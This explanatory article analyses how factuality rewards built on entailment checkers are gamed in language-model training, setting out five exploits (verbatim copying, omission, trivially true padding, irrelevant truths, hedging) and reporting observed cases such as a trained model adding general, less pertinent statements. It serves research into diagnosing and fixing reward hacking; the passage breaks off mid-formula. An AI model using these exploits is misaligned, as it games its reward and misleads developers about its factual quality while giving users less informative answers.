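# How entailment-based factuality rewards are gamed by trivially true text

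## How a factuality reward is computed

Some of what language models write is false. One remedy is to train a model with a *factuality reward*, a score from a program that compares the model's text with a source document or with evidence from a search engine. Training then makes high-scoring texts more likely. Developers use programs because human checking is slow and expensive. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) puts the cost of checking one short machine-written biography by hand at $4, and a training run can need scores for many thousands of texts.

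In mathematics and programming, the checker can be exact. Nearly everywhere else, as *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) observes, it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality developers want. A factuality checker measures whether the statements in a text have support, with little weight given to how informative they are. A model can therefore raise its reward with text that is true but nearly worthless, which researchers call reward hacking or gaming. Which worthless texts score well depends on how the checker works.

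### Faithfulness and factuality

A text is faithful if it agrees with the source document the model received. It is factual if it agrees with the world, which in practice means whatever evidence a search finds. A text can be either one without being the other. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would stand for mayor of London but didn't give the year of the election. The human-written summary added that it was 2016. This addition is factual because the year is correct, but unfaithful because the year doesn't appear in the article.

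Whether a checker should penalise such an addition is a matter of taste, and Maynez and colleagues would have allowed it. In their sample, though, over 90% of the material that summarizers added from outside the article was wrong, so for the systems of 2020, a rule against all additions penalised few correct ones. The rule also makes a model least likely to be penalised when it keeps to the source's wording.

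### Three ways to check a summary

Take an invented news item:

> The Tarn Island ferry stopped running on 3 March after inspectors found cracks in its hull. The operator expects repairs to take six weeks. Until then a free bus will carry passengers over the new bridge.

A model summarizes it like this:

> The Tarn Island ferry has stopped running because of cracks in its hull. Repairs will take six months.

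The opening sentence is right and the other is wrong.

The simplest checker treats the whole summary as one statement. One text *entails* another if the truth of the first makes the second true as well, and natural language inference (NLI) is the task of recognising this relation. An NLI model is a classifier that labels a pair of texts, the premise and the hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neither. Large training sets made such classifiers practical. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released one in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, with 570,000 sentence pairs that people had written from image captions. To score the ferry summary, the developer enters the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and uses the model's probability of entailment as the score. A good classifier gives a low score because of the six months. The developer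 can't tell from this score that the other sentence is correct, or where the mistake is.

Question answering gives a finer-grained score. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, a metric based on the idea that a faithful summary and its source should yield the same answers. QAGS picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, generates questions that they answer, and keeps the 20 most probable questions. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the score is the average word overlap between the paired answers. Suppose the ferry summary produces three questions. "What has stopped running?" and "Why has it stopped?" get matching answers, worth 1 each. "How long will repairs take?" gets "six months" from the summary and "six weeks" from the article. Half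 the words match, so this pair earns 0.5, and the summary scores about 0.83 despite a gross error.

Wang and colleagues compared QAGS with human judgments on two sets of news summaries and found that it agreed more closely with people on the set that reworded the articles less. On CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries stay close to the wording of the article, the correlation was 54.5 on a scale to 100, against 17.7 for a variant of ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap with a human-written reference. On XSum, where summaries reword much more heavily, the correlation was 17.5 for QAGS and lower still for ROUGE.

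### Splitting a text into claims

Neither method suits a long answer with dozens of statements. For these, researchers split the text into claims, which are short checkable statements, and check each one against evidence. This procedure is known as decompose-then-verify. The ferry summary contains perhaps four claims: the ferry has stopped running, its hull has cracks, the cracks are the reason for the stop, and repairs will take six months. The article supports three of them. If S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, the summary's *factual precision* is S/T, here 3/4. S alone is the *detail level*. *Coverage*, or recall, is the share of the facts a response should contain that it does contain, and neither S nor S/T measures it. The summary leaves out the free bus, but its S/T would be the same if the article had never mentioned a bus.

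FActScore, the metric of Min and colleagues, set the pattern in 2023. It scores biographies against Wikipedia:

1. A language model breaks the biography into atomic facts, each a short sentence with one piece of information.
2. A retriever fetches Wikipedia passages for each fact.
3. Another language model receives the passages and the fact, followed by "True or False?", and its answer settles the label.
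4. The score is the share of facts with the label "supported", averaged over all prompts that the model did not decline to answer.

The verification step is also an entailment check, with the retrieved passages as the premise and a single claim as the hypothesis. The reward therefore behaves like an NLI reward even when the verifier is not called an NLI classifier.

Min and colleagues assume that every atomic fact carries equal weight, so a person's nationality counts as much as the discovery that made the person famous. They also write that the score measures precision but not recall, and that a model that abstains often or writes fewer facts may score higher. In the human-annotated version, annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the prompt, and the published scores count such facts against the model. The automatic version has only two labels, supported and not supported.

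The best variants of the automatic version came within two percentage points of the score that human annotators gave to a whole model. They were less reliable on individual facts, and when ChatGPT served as the judge, most of its errors were unsupported facts that it marked as supported. These errors raise the score, but an evaluator who only wants to rank models can tolerate them. ChatGPT with retrieval still put the three tested models in the right order. Training, however, rewards each text separately, so a checker that errs towards "supported" rewards the model for unsupported facts.

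SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. It uses Google Search to find evidence. A claim such as "he won it twice" is useless as a search query, so a language model first rewrites each claim to stand alone. SAFE then applies a relevance check, which uses a language model to filter out claims that aren't worth verifying. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) examined this check on 211 claims. It discarded 11% of them, and more than half of those discarded were relevant. Song and colleagues also found that SAFE extracts claims nobody needs to verify, such as "3.2 is a number".

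VeriScore, a factuality metric, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state and include the times, places and qualifications needed to identify it. It leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. The extractor reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so it can replace pronouns with names without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then searches Google using each claim as the query, and a language model judges the claim against up to ten results. Three annotators compared claim lists from VeriScore and another metric, SAFE, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments.

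VeriScore has no relevance check. Song and colleagues saw little need for one because they had not seen models answer a question with unrelated facts. That was a reasonable conclusion about models that had not been trained to maximize the metric.

VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if the search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. In a test on 320 claims, human annotators found 55% supported by the search results, under 3% contradicted, and the rest inconclusive. Unsupported claims are therefore far more often inconclusive than contradicted, and a true but obscure detail can lower a model's reward as much as an invented one.

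VeriScore also includes a proxy for the missing recall. For each type of prompt, it sets a target K, the median number of claims that a range of models produce. Recall is S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims in the response. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall. If K is 20, a response with nine supported claims out of ten has precision 0.9, recall 0.45 and F1@K of 0.6. Because the target is only a count, any 20 supported claims will meet it, whatever they are about.

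VeriScore is still widely used. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 and sets K to the median number of supported claims, whereas Song and colleagues used the median number of all extracted claims. VeriScore results from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning the model under training, called the *policy*, writes responses to prompts, and an algorithm adjusts it so that the average reward rises. Left to itself this process tends to find the oddities of the reward function. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity to maximise is the average of

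r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r is the reward, π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the policy, and π₀(y|x) its probability under the starting model. If training has made a response much more probable than it used to be, the logarithm is large and eats into the reward. The coefficient β sets the price. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, combined such a penalty with an NLI reward so that the model would not forget how to summarize. The penalty limits how far the policy moves and is indifferent to the direction.

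Many recent projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the original work. The algorithm scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The update makes responses that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Older methods train a separate network to predict the expected reward, and GRPO saves memory by omitting it, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Since scores matter only relative to the rest of the group, even a small advantage can make a response more likely. If four answers have precision 0.90, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.86, and the one with 0.90 is also the least informative, the update favours less informative answers.

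Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids sampling during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presented it as a simpler substitute for a procedure that first fits a reward model to human preferences and then runs reinforcement learning on it. DPO needs only pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋, and minimises

−log σ( β · log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β · log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] ),

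where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, and the starting model π₀ again serves as an anchor. A factuality checker enters when the developer builds the pairs: sample several responses, score each, prefer the higher score. *Mask-DPO* (2025) scores a response by its fraction of correct sentences, and then lets the model learn only from the correct sentences of the preferred response and the incorrect ones of the rejected response. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) draws on several checkers at once to decide which summary wins.

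DPO on a fixed set of pairs is offline training, because the responses were generated before training began. GRPO is online, so the checker must score new responses as the policy produces them. The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, search and verification requests in parallel, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is another attempt at a faster checker. Online training also gives the policy more chances to come upon a weakness in the checker, because the checker scores each new behavior as it appears.

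### From summaries to open-ended answers

Entailment was first used in 2017 to correct another reward, a phrase-matching score for video captions. In 2018 it became a reward in its own right, in summarization. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) trained an NLI classifier on Bowman and colleagues' corpus and on Multi-NLI, a later collection with sentences from ten kinds of source. The human-written reference summary was the premise, each sentence of the generated summary was a hypothesis, and the reward was the average probability of entailment. Using the full article as the premise worked less well, most likely because the classifier had never seen premises of that length in training.

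Pasunuru and Bansal found that very short sentences got misleadingly high scores, so they multiplied the reward by the length of the generated summary divided by the length of the reference. This early entailment reward therefore already penalized summaries shorter than the reference. But the factor as they wrote it has no upper limit, so a summary longer than the reference earns a bonus. Entailment improved only slightly, with the average score of the summaries rising from 27.2% to 29.0% by their own classifier.

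*Ensure the Correctness of the Summary* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) took a different approach to shortening a single sentence. It generated variants of the reference summary, gave more weight to those that were close to the reference and entailed by the source, and trained the model to reproduce them. Because the variants were based on a human-written summary and not the model's own output, there was less room for strange solutions. Five postgraduates judged 500 summaries. The plain model got 60.6% right, a model with an improved encoder got 69.4%, and that model with the entailment methods added got 74.2%. The entailment methods therefore accounted for less than half of the total improvement, and part of their contribution came from another change to the encoder, unrelated to the reward.

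An open-ended question comes with no source document, so using the method outside summarization required a way to fetch evidence for each claim. FActScore provided one, and within months Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used it for training in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had a Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, scored them with FActScore, and made a DPO pair from every two biographies of the same person with unequal scores, up to 45 pairs per person. They did the same with answers to medical questions. Compared with the ordinary chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the trained model's factual error rate was 58% lower for biographies and 40% lower for medical answers. It also made more correct statements than the model before this training, so it had not reduced errors simply by saying less.

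In 2025, Chen and colleagues moved from fixed pairs to online reinforcement learning, with VeriScore inside the training loop. They found that precision alone did not work as a reward in this setting, so they added terms for detail and answer quality. Independent checks have since cast doubt on how much these methods achieve. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt five of them, including Chen and colleagues', and trained the same Llama model with each. Apart from two cases on long-form prompts, none was significantly better than the untrained model on any of four test sets. The run of Chen and colleagues' method used about a tenth of the original training steps, so it is weak evidence against that method. The study also found that the design of the reward mattered more than the choice between online and offline training, and that models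 exploited the rewards through format, length or brevity.

### What counts as gaming

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when a reward can be hacked. The proxy is the reward used in training, and the true reward is the one the designers care about. The pair is *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic therefore earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but a lower true reward.

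Skalse and colleagues proved that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy reward is safe from hacking only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards scores every policy the same. As they concede, the theorem shows that hacking is possible, not how likely it is. For factuality rewards, it rules out a checker that nobody can game but leaves open how easily a given checker can be gamed.

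*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical test, under which reward hacking has occurred when the trained policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. For factuality rewards, it is useful to define gaming slightly more widely, as raising the measured reward without improving what the designers wanted to measure. If a model raises its score by padding its answers with safe remarks, that counts as gaming even if the informative part of the answers is unchanged.

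Five exploits recur, and the ferry article can illustrate them. The first is copying sentences word for word from the article, which is sure to entail them. Wang and colleagues noted that QAGS reaches its maximum when the "summary" is the entire source. The second is omission. A model that writes only "The ferry has stopped running" gets a perfect S/T but leaves out the cracks, the repairs and the bus. The third is raising the count of supported statements with obvious or repeated claims. These are either trivially true claims, which would hold for almost any subject of the kind ("the ferry carries passengers"), or one fact in several wordings. The fourth is adding irrelevant truths, or filler claims, which are supported but don't help to answer the prompt, such as a correct account of how shipyards weld steel. The fifth is hedging, as in "repairs may take some time", which would be true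 whether they took six weeks or six years.

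## Why trivially true text scores well

"Repairs may take some time" is a safer sentence than "repairs will take six weeks", even if the checker never makes a mistake. The advantage comes from the scoring rule, the formula that turns the checker's labels into a reward. A developer can work through the reasoning for any proposed reward before training starts, using only elementary probability.

### Weaker statements are safer

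If statement A entails statement B, then B is true whenever A is true, and perhaps in other situations too, so B is at least as probable as A. "Repairs will take six weeks" entails "repairs will take more than a month", which entails "repairs will take some time", so each vaguer statement is at least as probable as the one before it. This holds whatever the writer has read about the ferry. Leaving something out also makes a text logically weaker, since "the ferry has stopped because of cracks in its hull" entails "the ferry has stopped".

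The same logic applies to a checker that compares a summary with its source. If the article entails A and A entails B, then the article entails B. A perfect checker that accepts a sentence must therefore accept every weaker version of it, and it may also accept weaker versions of a sentence it rejects. The ferry summary's "six months" was wrong, but "more than a month" would have passed, and the correct "six weeks" would have scored no higher than that.

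According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that the more informative a theory is, the less probable it is. He therefore rejected the view, held by many social scientists, that the more probable of two theories is the better one. He thought science should look for informative theories that are improbable but close to the truth, because they make predictions that a test can refute. A factuality reward tests claims without requiring them to be informative.

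Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, put numbers on content. Their running example is a census of three inhabitants, each male or female and young or old, which has 64 possible results. Let m(p) be the probability of a statement p before anyone has seen any evidence. If all 64 results are equally probable, m(p) is the share of them in which p is true. The two measures of content are

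cont(p) = 1 − m(p) and inf(p) = −log₂ m(p).

"The first inhabitant is female" is true in 32 of the 64 results, so its cont is 0.5 and its inf is 1. "The first is a young man and the second a young woman" is true in only 4, so its cont is 0.94 and its inf is 4. A tautology, a statement true by logic alone, is true in all 64 and scores zero on both measures.

Cont is the share of possibilities that a statement rules out, while inf is the number of times it cuts them in half. Carnap and Bar-Hillel wanted both measures because they add up differently. In a series of independent yes-or-no facts, the first adds 1/2 to cont, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, while each adds 1 to inf. A statement that follows from earlier text adds nothing to either measure. For example, "the ferry stopped running in March" adds nothing after "the ferry stopped running on 3 March", but factual precision counts it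 as one more supported claim.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply the idea to claims about real people. They estimate how many entries in Wikidata, a public database, fit a given claim. Of 12,352,844 people in the database, 135,340 were born in England and 20,313 in London. Their measure is

1 − log(number of people who fit) / log(number of people),

which amounts to inf divided by the value it would have if only one person fitted. "Born in London" gets 0.39, "born in England" 0.28 and "is a person" 0. Factual precision counts each of the three as one supported claim if it is true.

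Goren and colleagues deliberately weaken doubtful claims to make long answers more reliable, and use the measure to track how much information is lost. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which also replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones, warns that vagueness alone could make a weak system look trustworthy. It recommends reporting both precision and how much specificity remains.

The inverse relation between content and probability is exact only for m, the probability before any evidence. A specific claim such as "born in London" carries almost no risk of error if the model has learned the person's biography well, so making it vaguer raises the expected score little. Vagueness raises the score most when the model is unsure, and in those cases the vaguer claim may also be more honest.

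Rewarding content by itself would not help either. A contradiction is true in no possible situation, so it has the maximum cont of 1 and an infinite inf. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this and called such a sentence "too informative to be true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives a more ordinary example. A caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200" is true, but the false statement is more informative and would be far more useful to the caterer. A checker that labels claims supported or unsupported gives the range full credit and the false estimate none.

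A claim's content also differs from its usefulness. By Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures, "17 × 19 = 323" has no content, although it may be the answer someone needs. A statement of a ferry's hull number has a lot of content, but few passengers need it. A measure of content can therefore be used to detect trivially true claims, but not specific claims that are irrelevant.

### Scoring a text as a whole

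A checker that treats a text as one statement should accept it only if every detail is right. Suppose a model can offer ten independent details, each with a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With three details, it is about 0.86. A model that drops seven of its ten details therefore raises its average reward by about 0.26 without making any of the remaining details more likely to be correct.

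A better-informed model gains less by leaving out details, but it still gains. If each detail has a 99% chance of being true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.90 for ten details and 0.97 for three. This calculation assumes the details are independent, but the argument doesn't need that assumption, because the probability that every statement in a set is true can never exceed the probability that every statement in a subset is true. Real NLI classifiers return a probability that may not closely follow the product of the individual probabilities, though a perfect classifier would match it on average.

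Adding a trivially true claim barely changes the chance of acceptance here, because it multiplies that chance by a number very close to 1. A model therefore neither gains nor loses by adding such claims, and its overall incentive is to say less.

### The arithmetic of factual precision

When a checker scores claims separately, one mistake no longer makes the whole text fail. If every claim is 95% certain, the expected S/T is 0.95 whether the text contains one claim or ten, so a model can't raise its expected factual precision by writing more or less. But some claims are safer than others, and a model can raise its score by making a larger share of its claims safe ones.

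Take a text with S supported claims out of T, and add a claim whose chance of support is p. The expected score becomes (S + p)/(T + 1). This exceeds the old score if

T(S + p) > S(T + 1).

The term ST appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves Tp > S, or

p > S/T.

If S of a text's T claims are supported, adding a claim with probability p of being supported changes the expected score by (p − S/T)/(T + 1). The expected score therefore rises exactly when p is above the text's current precision, S/T. Likewise, removing a claim that is less likely to be supported than average raises the expected score. This condition does not include what the claim is about or how much it tells the reader.

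A trivially true claim has an entailment probability p of almost 1, so adding one raises the score of any text that contains a mistake. Suppose a response has ten claims, six of them supported, for a precision of 0.60. Adding one trivial claim raises precision to 7/11, or 0.64, and adding ten raises it to 16/20, or 0.80. Each added claim helps less than the one before. Reaching 0.90 takes thirty trivial claims, and precision can't reach 1.00 while the four mistakes remain. Deleting claims is faster, because a response cut to a single supported claim has a precision of 1.00.

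The trivial claims can even be identical. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by stating ten times that he is human. On Carnap and Bar-Hillel's account, the first statement has almost no content, given that the text is about a person, and the nine repetitions have none. Jiang and colleagues respond by removing repetitions and weighting the remaining claims by −log P, which is the same measure as Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf.

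Padding also increases a policy's incentive to leave out real information that it is unsure of. Adding a detail with a 70% chance of support raises the expected score of a response with a precision of 0.60. Once ten trivial claims have brought the precision up to 0.80, adding the same detail lowers the expected score.

Some rewards use S/(T + 1) in place of S/T. Chen and colleagues include this smoothed precision as one term of a larger reward, and they add the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when a response contains no claims. It also changes what the model gains by shortening or padding, as five versions of the same response illustrate:

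| Version of the response | S | T | S/T | S/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Ten trivial claims added | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Only one safe claim kept | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Only two safe claims kept | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Four unsupported claims removed | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Under plain precision, the response that keeps all six correct claims ties with the response that keeps only one. Chen and colleagues criticize plain precision for the same reason. A single correct fact and a detailed answer with 50 facts and no errors both get perfect precision, although the single fact is much easier to produce. With smoothing, the single fact scores 0.50 and the detailed answer scores 0.98.

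In the worked case, smoothing removes the gain from shrinking to one claim, which scores 0.50 against the original response's 0.55. But the protection is weak, since two safe claims score 0.67. Amatya and colleagues rewrite the smoothed score as PT/(1 + T), where P is the ordinary precision and T is the number of claims. The factor T/(1 + T) is 0.50 for one claim, 0.91 for ten and 0.98 for fifty, so it penalises extremely short responses heavily but hardly distinguishes medium-length responses from long ones.

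Padding still raises the score. With the new denominator, the condition becomes p > S/(T + 1), which is a slightly lower bar than before. Padding now helps even a response without mistakes. Ten trivial additions take a response with six supported claims out of six from 6/7 to 16/17, or from 0.86 to 0.94, whereas they would add nothing under plain precision.

In the table, removing the four mistakes raises smoothed precision more than adding ten trivial claims does, so a model that can tell its correct claims from its incorrect ones scores higher by removing the incorrect ones than by padding. But padding doesn't require that ability. A model can add "he was a person" to any biography, even one about someone it knows nothing about.

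### Flaws of the rule and errors of the checker

All these calculations assume a checker that labels every claim correctly. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that answers every question by reciting the same Wikipedia article. Its answers would be nearly useless, but they would be detailed and accurate, and a perfect checker would accept almost every claim in them. They saw a milder form of this in training when they rewarded smoothed precision together with the number of supported claims. The model added general statements that were less pertinent to the question but correct, so a more accurate checker would still have accepted them.

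Real checkers do make mistakes, and these alter the arithmetic because p is the chance that the checker accepts a claim, which differs from the chance that the claim is true. If t is the chance of truth, a the chance that the checker accepts such a claim when it is true, and b the chance that it accepts it when false, then

p = t·a + (1 − t)·b.

Suppose a model is 90% sure of an obscure detail, and the checker accepts such details 70% of the time when they are true and 5% of the time when they are false. The probability p that the checker accepts this detail is then 0.635. Adding it to a response with a precision of 0.70 lowers the expected score, whereas with a perfect checker p would be 0.9 and adding it would raise the expected score. A trivially true claim doesn't carry a comparable risk, because almost any source will support it.

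Those numbers are invented, but Amatya and colleagues found errors of this kind in VeriScore. Two annotators labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of six model variants, without seeing the automatic labels. Where the annotators agreed, the evidence supported about 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted, but also about 35% of those it rejected. Amatya and colleagues also checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article, and its passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Both problems affect less well-documented facts the most, so they strengthen the scoring rule's existing bias towards the obvious.

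The 97% figure suggests that these models received most of their credit for claims with real support, but it comes from fairly light training. A policy trained longer against the same checker might learn to produce more of the rare false claims that VeriScore accepts.

Four of the exploits illustrated by the ferry article depend on the scoring rule: omission, trivially true claims, irrelevant truths and hedging. They would work even against a perfect checker, because none requires the model to write anything false. Repetition also depends on the rule if the rule counts a supported claim every time the text makes it. A better verifier would not fix these exploits, so developers need to change what the rule counts. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), for instance, gives credit only to parts of a response that are both correct and necessary, while F-scores add a target for the amount of supported content.

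Other ways of raising the score work only if the checker makes mistakes. A policy could learn to invent the kind of unsupported fact that Min and colleagues' judge accepted, or to write the very short sentences that Pasunuru and Bansal's classifier overrated. A better checker would help in these cases, and a second checker that makes different mistakes might also help.

A developer can tell the two problems apart by having people label the claims in a sample of high-scoring responses, then recomputing the reward from those labels. If the reward falls sharply, the policy has been exploiting the checker's errors. If it stays high and readers still find the responses poor, the problem is the scoring rule.

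Even a perfect checker must accept a sentence copied from the source, but it would also accept an accurate paraphrase. A real checker may wrongly reject the paraphrase, so copying can earn a higher reward than paraphrasing.

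## Copying the source and leaving out detail

Copying raises the reward partly because NLI models tend to treat shared words as evidence of entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) demonstrated this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs.

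An entailment classifier might take shortcuts. It might accept any rearrangement of the premise's words, and so wrongly judge that "the doctors visited the lawyer" entails "the lawyer visited the doctors". It might accept any unbroken run of words from the premise, such as "the lawyer danced" from "the senator near the lawyer danced". Or it might accept any complete clause from the premise, such as "the artist slept" from "if the artist slept, the actor ran".

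McCoy and colleagues tested four classifiers trained on Multi-NLI, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. The classifiers were almost always right when a shortcut gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was under 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT misclassified every pair in which the subject and object were swapped. The training data caused much of the problem. Multi-NLI has 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 contain a negation, which a classifier can learn to treat as a special case. Adding pairs like those in HANS to the training data made the errors less severe.

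A classifier that accepts any complete clause can give a high score even to an unfaithful fragment. Suppose the ferry article went on, "If inspectors find more cracks, the operator will scrap the ferry." The classifier would accept "the operator will scrap the ferry" because it is a complete clause, copied verbatim, although the article doesn't entail it.

Checkers have improved since 2019, but they are still more likely to accept text that stays close to the source. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. They took about 22,000 sentences that two models had written mostly in their own words and sorted them by similarity to the nearest sentence in the passages. A checker with 7 billion parameters accepted 91% of the most similar third and 75% of the least similar third.

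Some of that gap is justified, because rewording can introduce errors. In a separate set of 131,087 human-labeled sentences, Pham and colleagues found errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others. Copying would therefore raise the reward even if the checker had no bias.

### Measuring how much a summary copies

A summary is abstractive if it rewords its source and extractive if it reuses the source's sentences. Two numbers measure how extractive a summary is. *Word overlap* is the share of the summary's words that also appear in the source. (Researchers call this coverage, but it is unrelated to coverage in the sense of recall.) *Density* also accounts for the length of the copied runs. It is the sum of the squares of their lengths in words, divided by the number of words in the summary.

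The sentence "The Tarn Island ferry has stopped running because of cracks in its hull" has 13 words. It shares runs of four, two and four words with the article. Its word overlap is therefore 10/13, or 77%, and its density is (16 + 4 + 16)/13, or 2.8. The article's first sentence, copied whole, has an overlap of 100% and a density of 16.

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared two entailment-based metrics with density, a measure of how much a summary copies long passages from its source. FactCC is a classifier trained partly on source sentences with artificial errors, and DAE checks each grammatical link between two words of a summary. The summaries came from 16 systems run on CNN/Daily Mail, and human raters had already scored them for faithfulness. FactCC correlated at 0.59 with density but only 0.36 with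 the human scores, and DAE correlated at 0.76 and 0.38. Density alone predicted the human scores about as well as DAE and better than FactCC, even though it contains no information about meaning.

These metrics can still look good when compared across a broad set of systems. Durmus and colleagues checked how often each metric ranked a pair of systems in the same order as people did. Across all pairs, FactCC agreed with people 79% of the time, DAE 80% and density 81%. They then kept only the systems that were both faithful, with a human score above 4.5 out of 5, and fairly abstractive, with a density below 30. Agreement fell to about 38% for both FactCC and DAE, which is worse than chance. The exact figure is uncertain because the group is small and its human scores are close together, but the metrics lost most of their value once the systems no longer differed much in copying.

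Training may depend on these harder comparisons, because the responses that GRPO compares often resemble each other more than the outputs of 16 different systems do. If a checker's scores barely reflect which of several similar paraphrases is more faithful, the one with a few more copied words can score highest.

Durmus and colleagues used adversarial training to make a metric depend less on copying. They gave a FactCC-style classifier a second task, predicting a summary's density from the classifier's internal representation, and reversed the training signal from that task, so the classifier learned features that contain little information about density. Its correlation with density dropped to 0.28, and its agreement with people rose to 59% within the abstractive, faithful group and 85% overall. The same network without the second task reached 28% and 78%, so the improvement came from the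 adversarial training. But 59% is not far above chance, and the experiment tested the metric on existing systems, not on a policy trained to maximise it.

### Is the model more faithful than its copying predicts?

If copying alone raises faithfulness, a higher faithfulness score after training is weak evidence that the model paraphrases more accurately. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a question-answering metric, reported early on that factual errors became more frequent as models wrote more abstractive sentences. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) turned this observation into a test.

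Ladhak and colleagues divided the training data into four parts by how much the human-written summaries overlapped in wording with their articles, and trained a separate BART model, a standard summarizer, on each part. These four control models had no special training for faithfulness. For 200 articles, three people judged whether each model's summary was faithful. On Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, the control that copied least had 50% overlap and 72% faithfulness, and the one that copied most had 87% overlap and 89% faithfulness. A line through the four controls shows the faithfulness a developer can get just by choosing how closely the training summaries copy their articles. A method has improved what they call *effective faithfulness* only if it lies above that line.

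The table applies the test to the Gigaword results. Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model predicts unusually poorly, since many of these contain unsupported statements. The DAE method trains only on the words of each summary that DAE classifies as factual. The selector chooses among the outputs of the four controls. The last column interpolates linearly between neighbouring controls.

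| System | Word overlap (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Controls at the same overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| DAE method | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

Loss Truncation raises faithfulness by 3.8 points over ordinary training but doesn't beat the controls. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that recent methods owe most of their improvement to copying. Their Gigaword figures support a milder claim. Along the line, Loss Truncation's extra overlap corresponds to a gain of only 0.7 points, so copying alone doesn't explain its lead over ordinary training, which falls well below the line. But a developer could have achieved the same faithfulness by training on a more extractive part of the data. On WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, the DAE method was above the line, but Loss Truncation again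 was not.

The selector shows that faithful paraphrase is possible. It is a version of FactCC that Ladhak and colleagues trained further on their human judgments. From four summaries of each article, it picks the most abstractive one it considers faithful. Its results lay above the line on both datasets. When summaries were chosen using the human judgments directly, faithfulness on Gigaword reached 98% with only 64% overlap, so the four candidates nearly always included an acceptable paraphrase.

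A developer could apply the same test to a factuality reward by plotting the trained policy against control models at several levels of copying. This requires reference summaries that vary in how much they copy. During training, the warning sign is that density rises together with the reward. The developer can compute density at every step because the calculation doesn't require a model.

### Training directly on entailment

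Roit and colleagues trained summarizers against an NLI model and recorded both exploits. They used XSum, where each summary is the opening sentence of a BBC article and the model sees only the rest. The opening sentence often contains details that the rest doesn't repeat, so a model that learns from these summaries also learns to add unsupported details. For a summary y of an article x, the reward was

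(1 − α) · log P + α · log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)],

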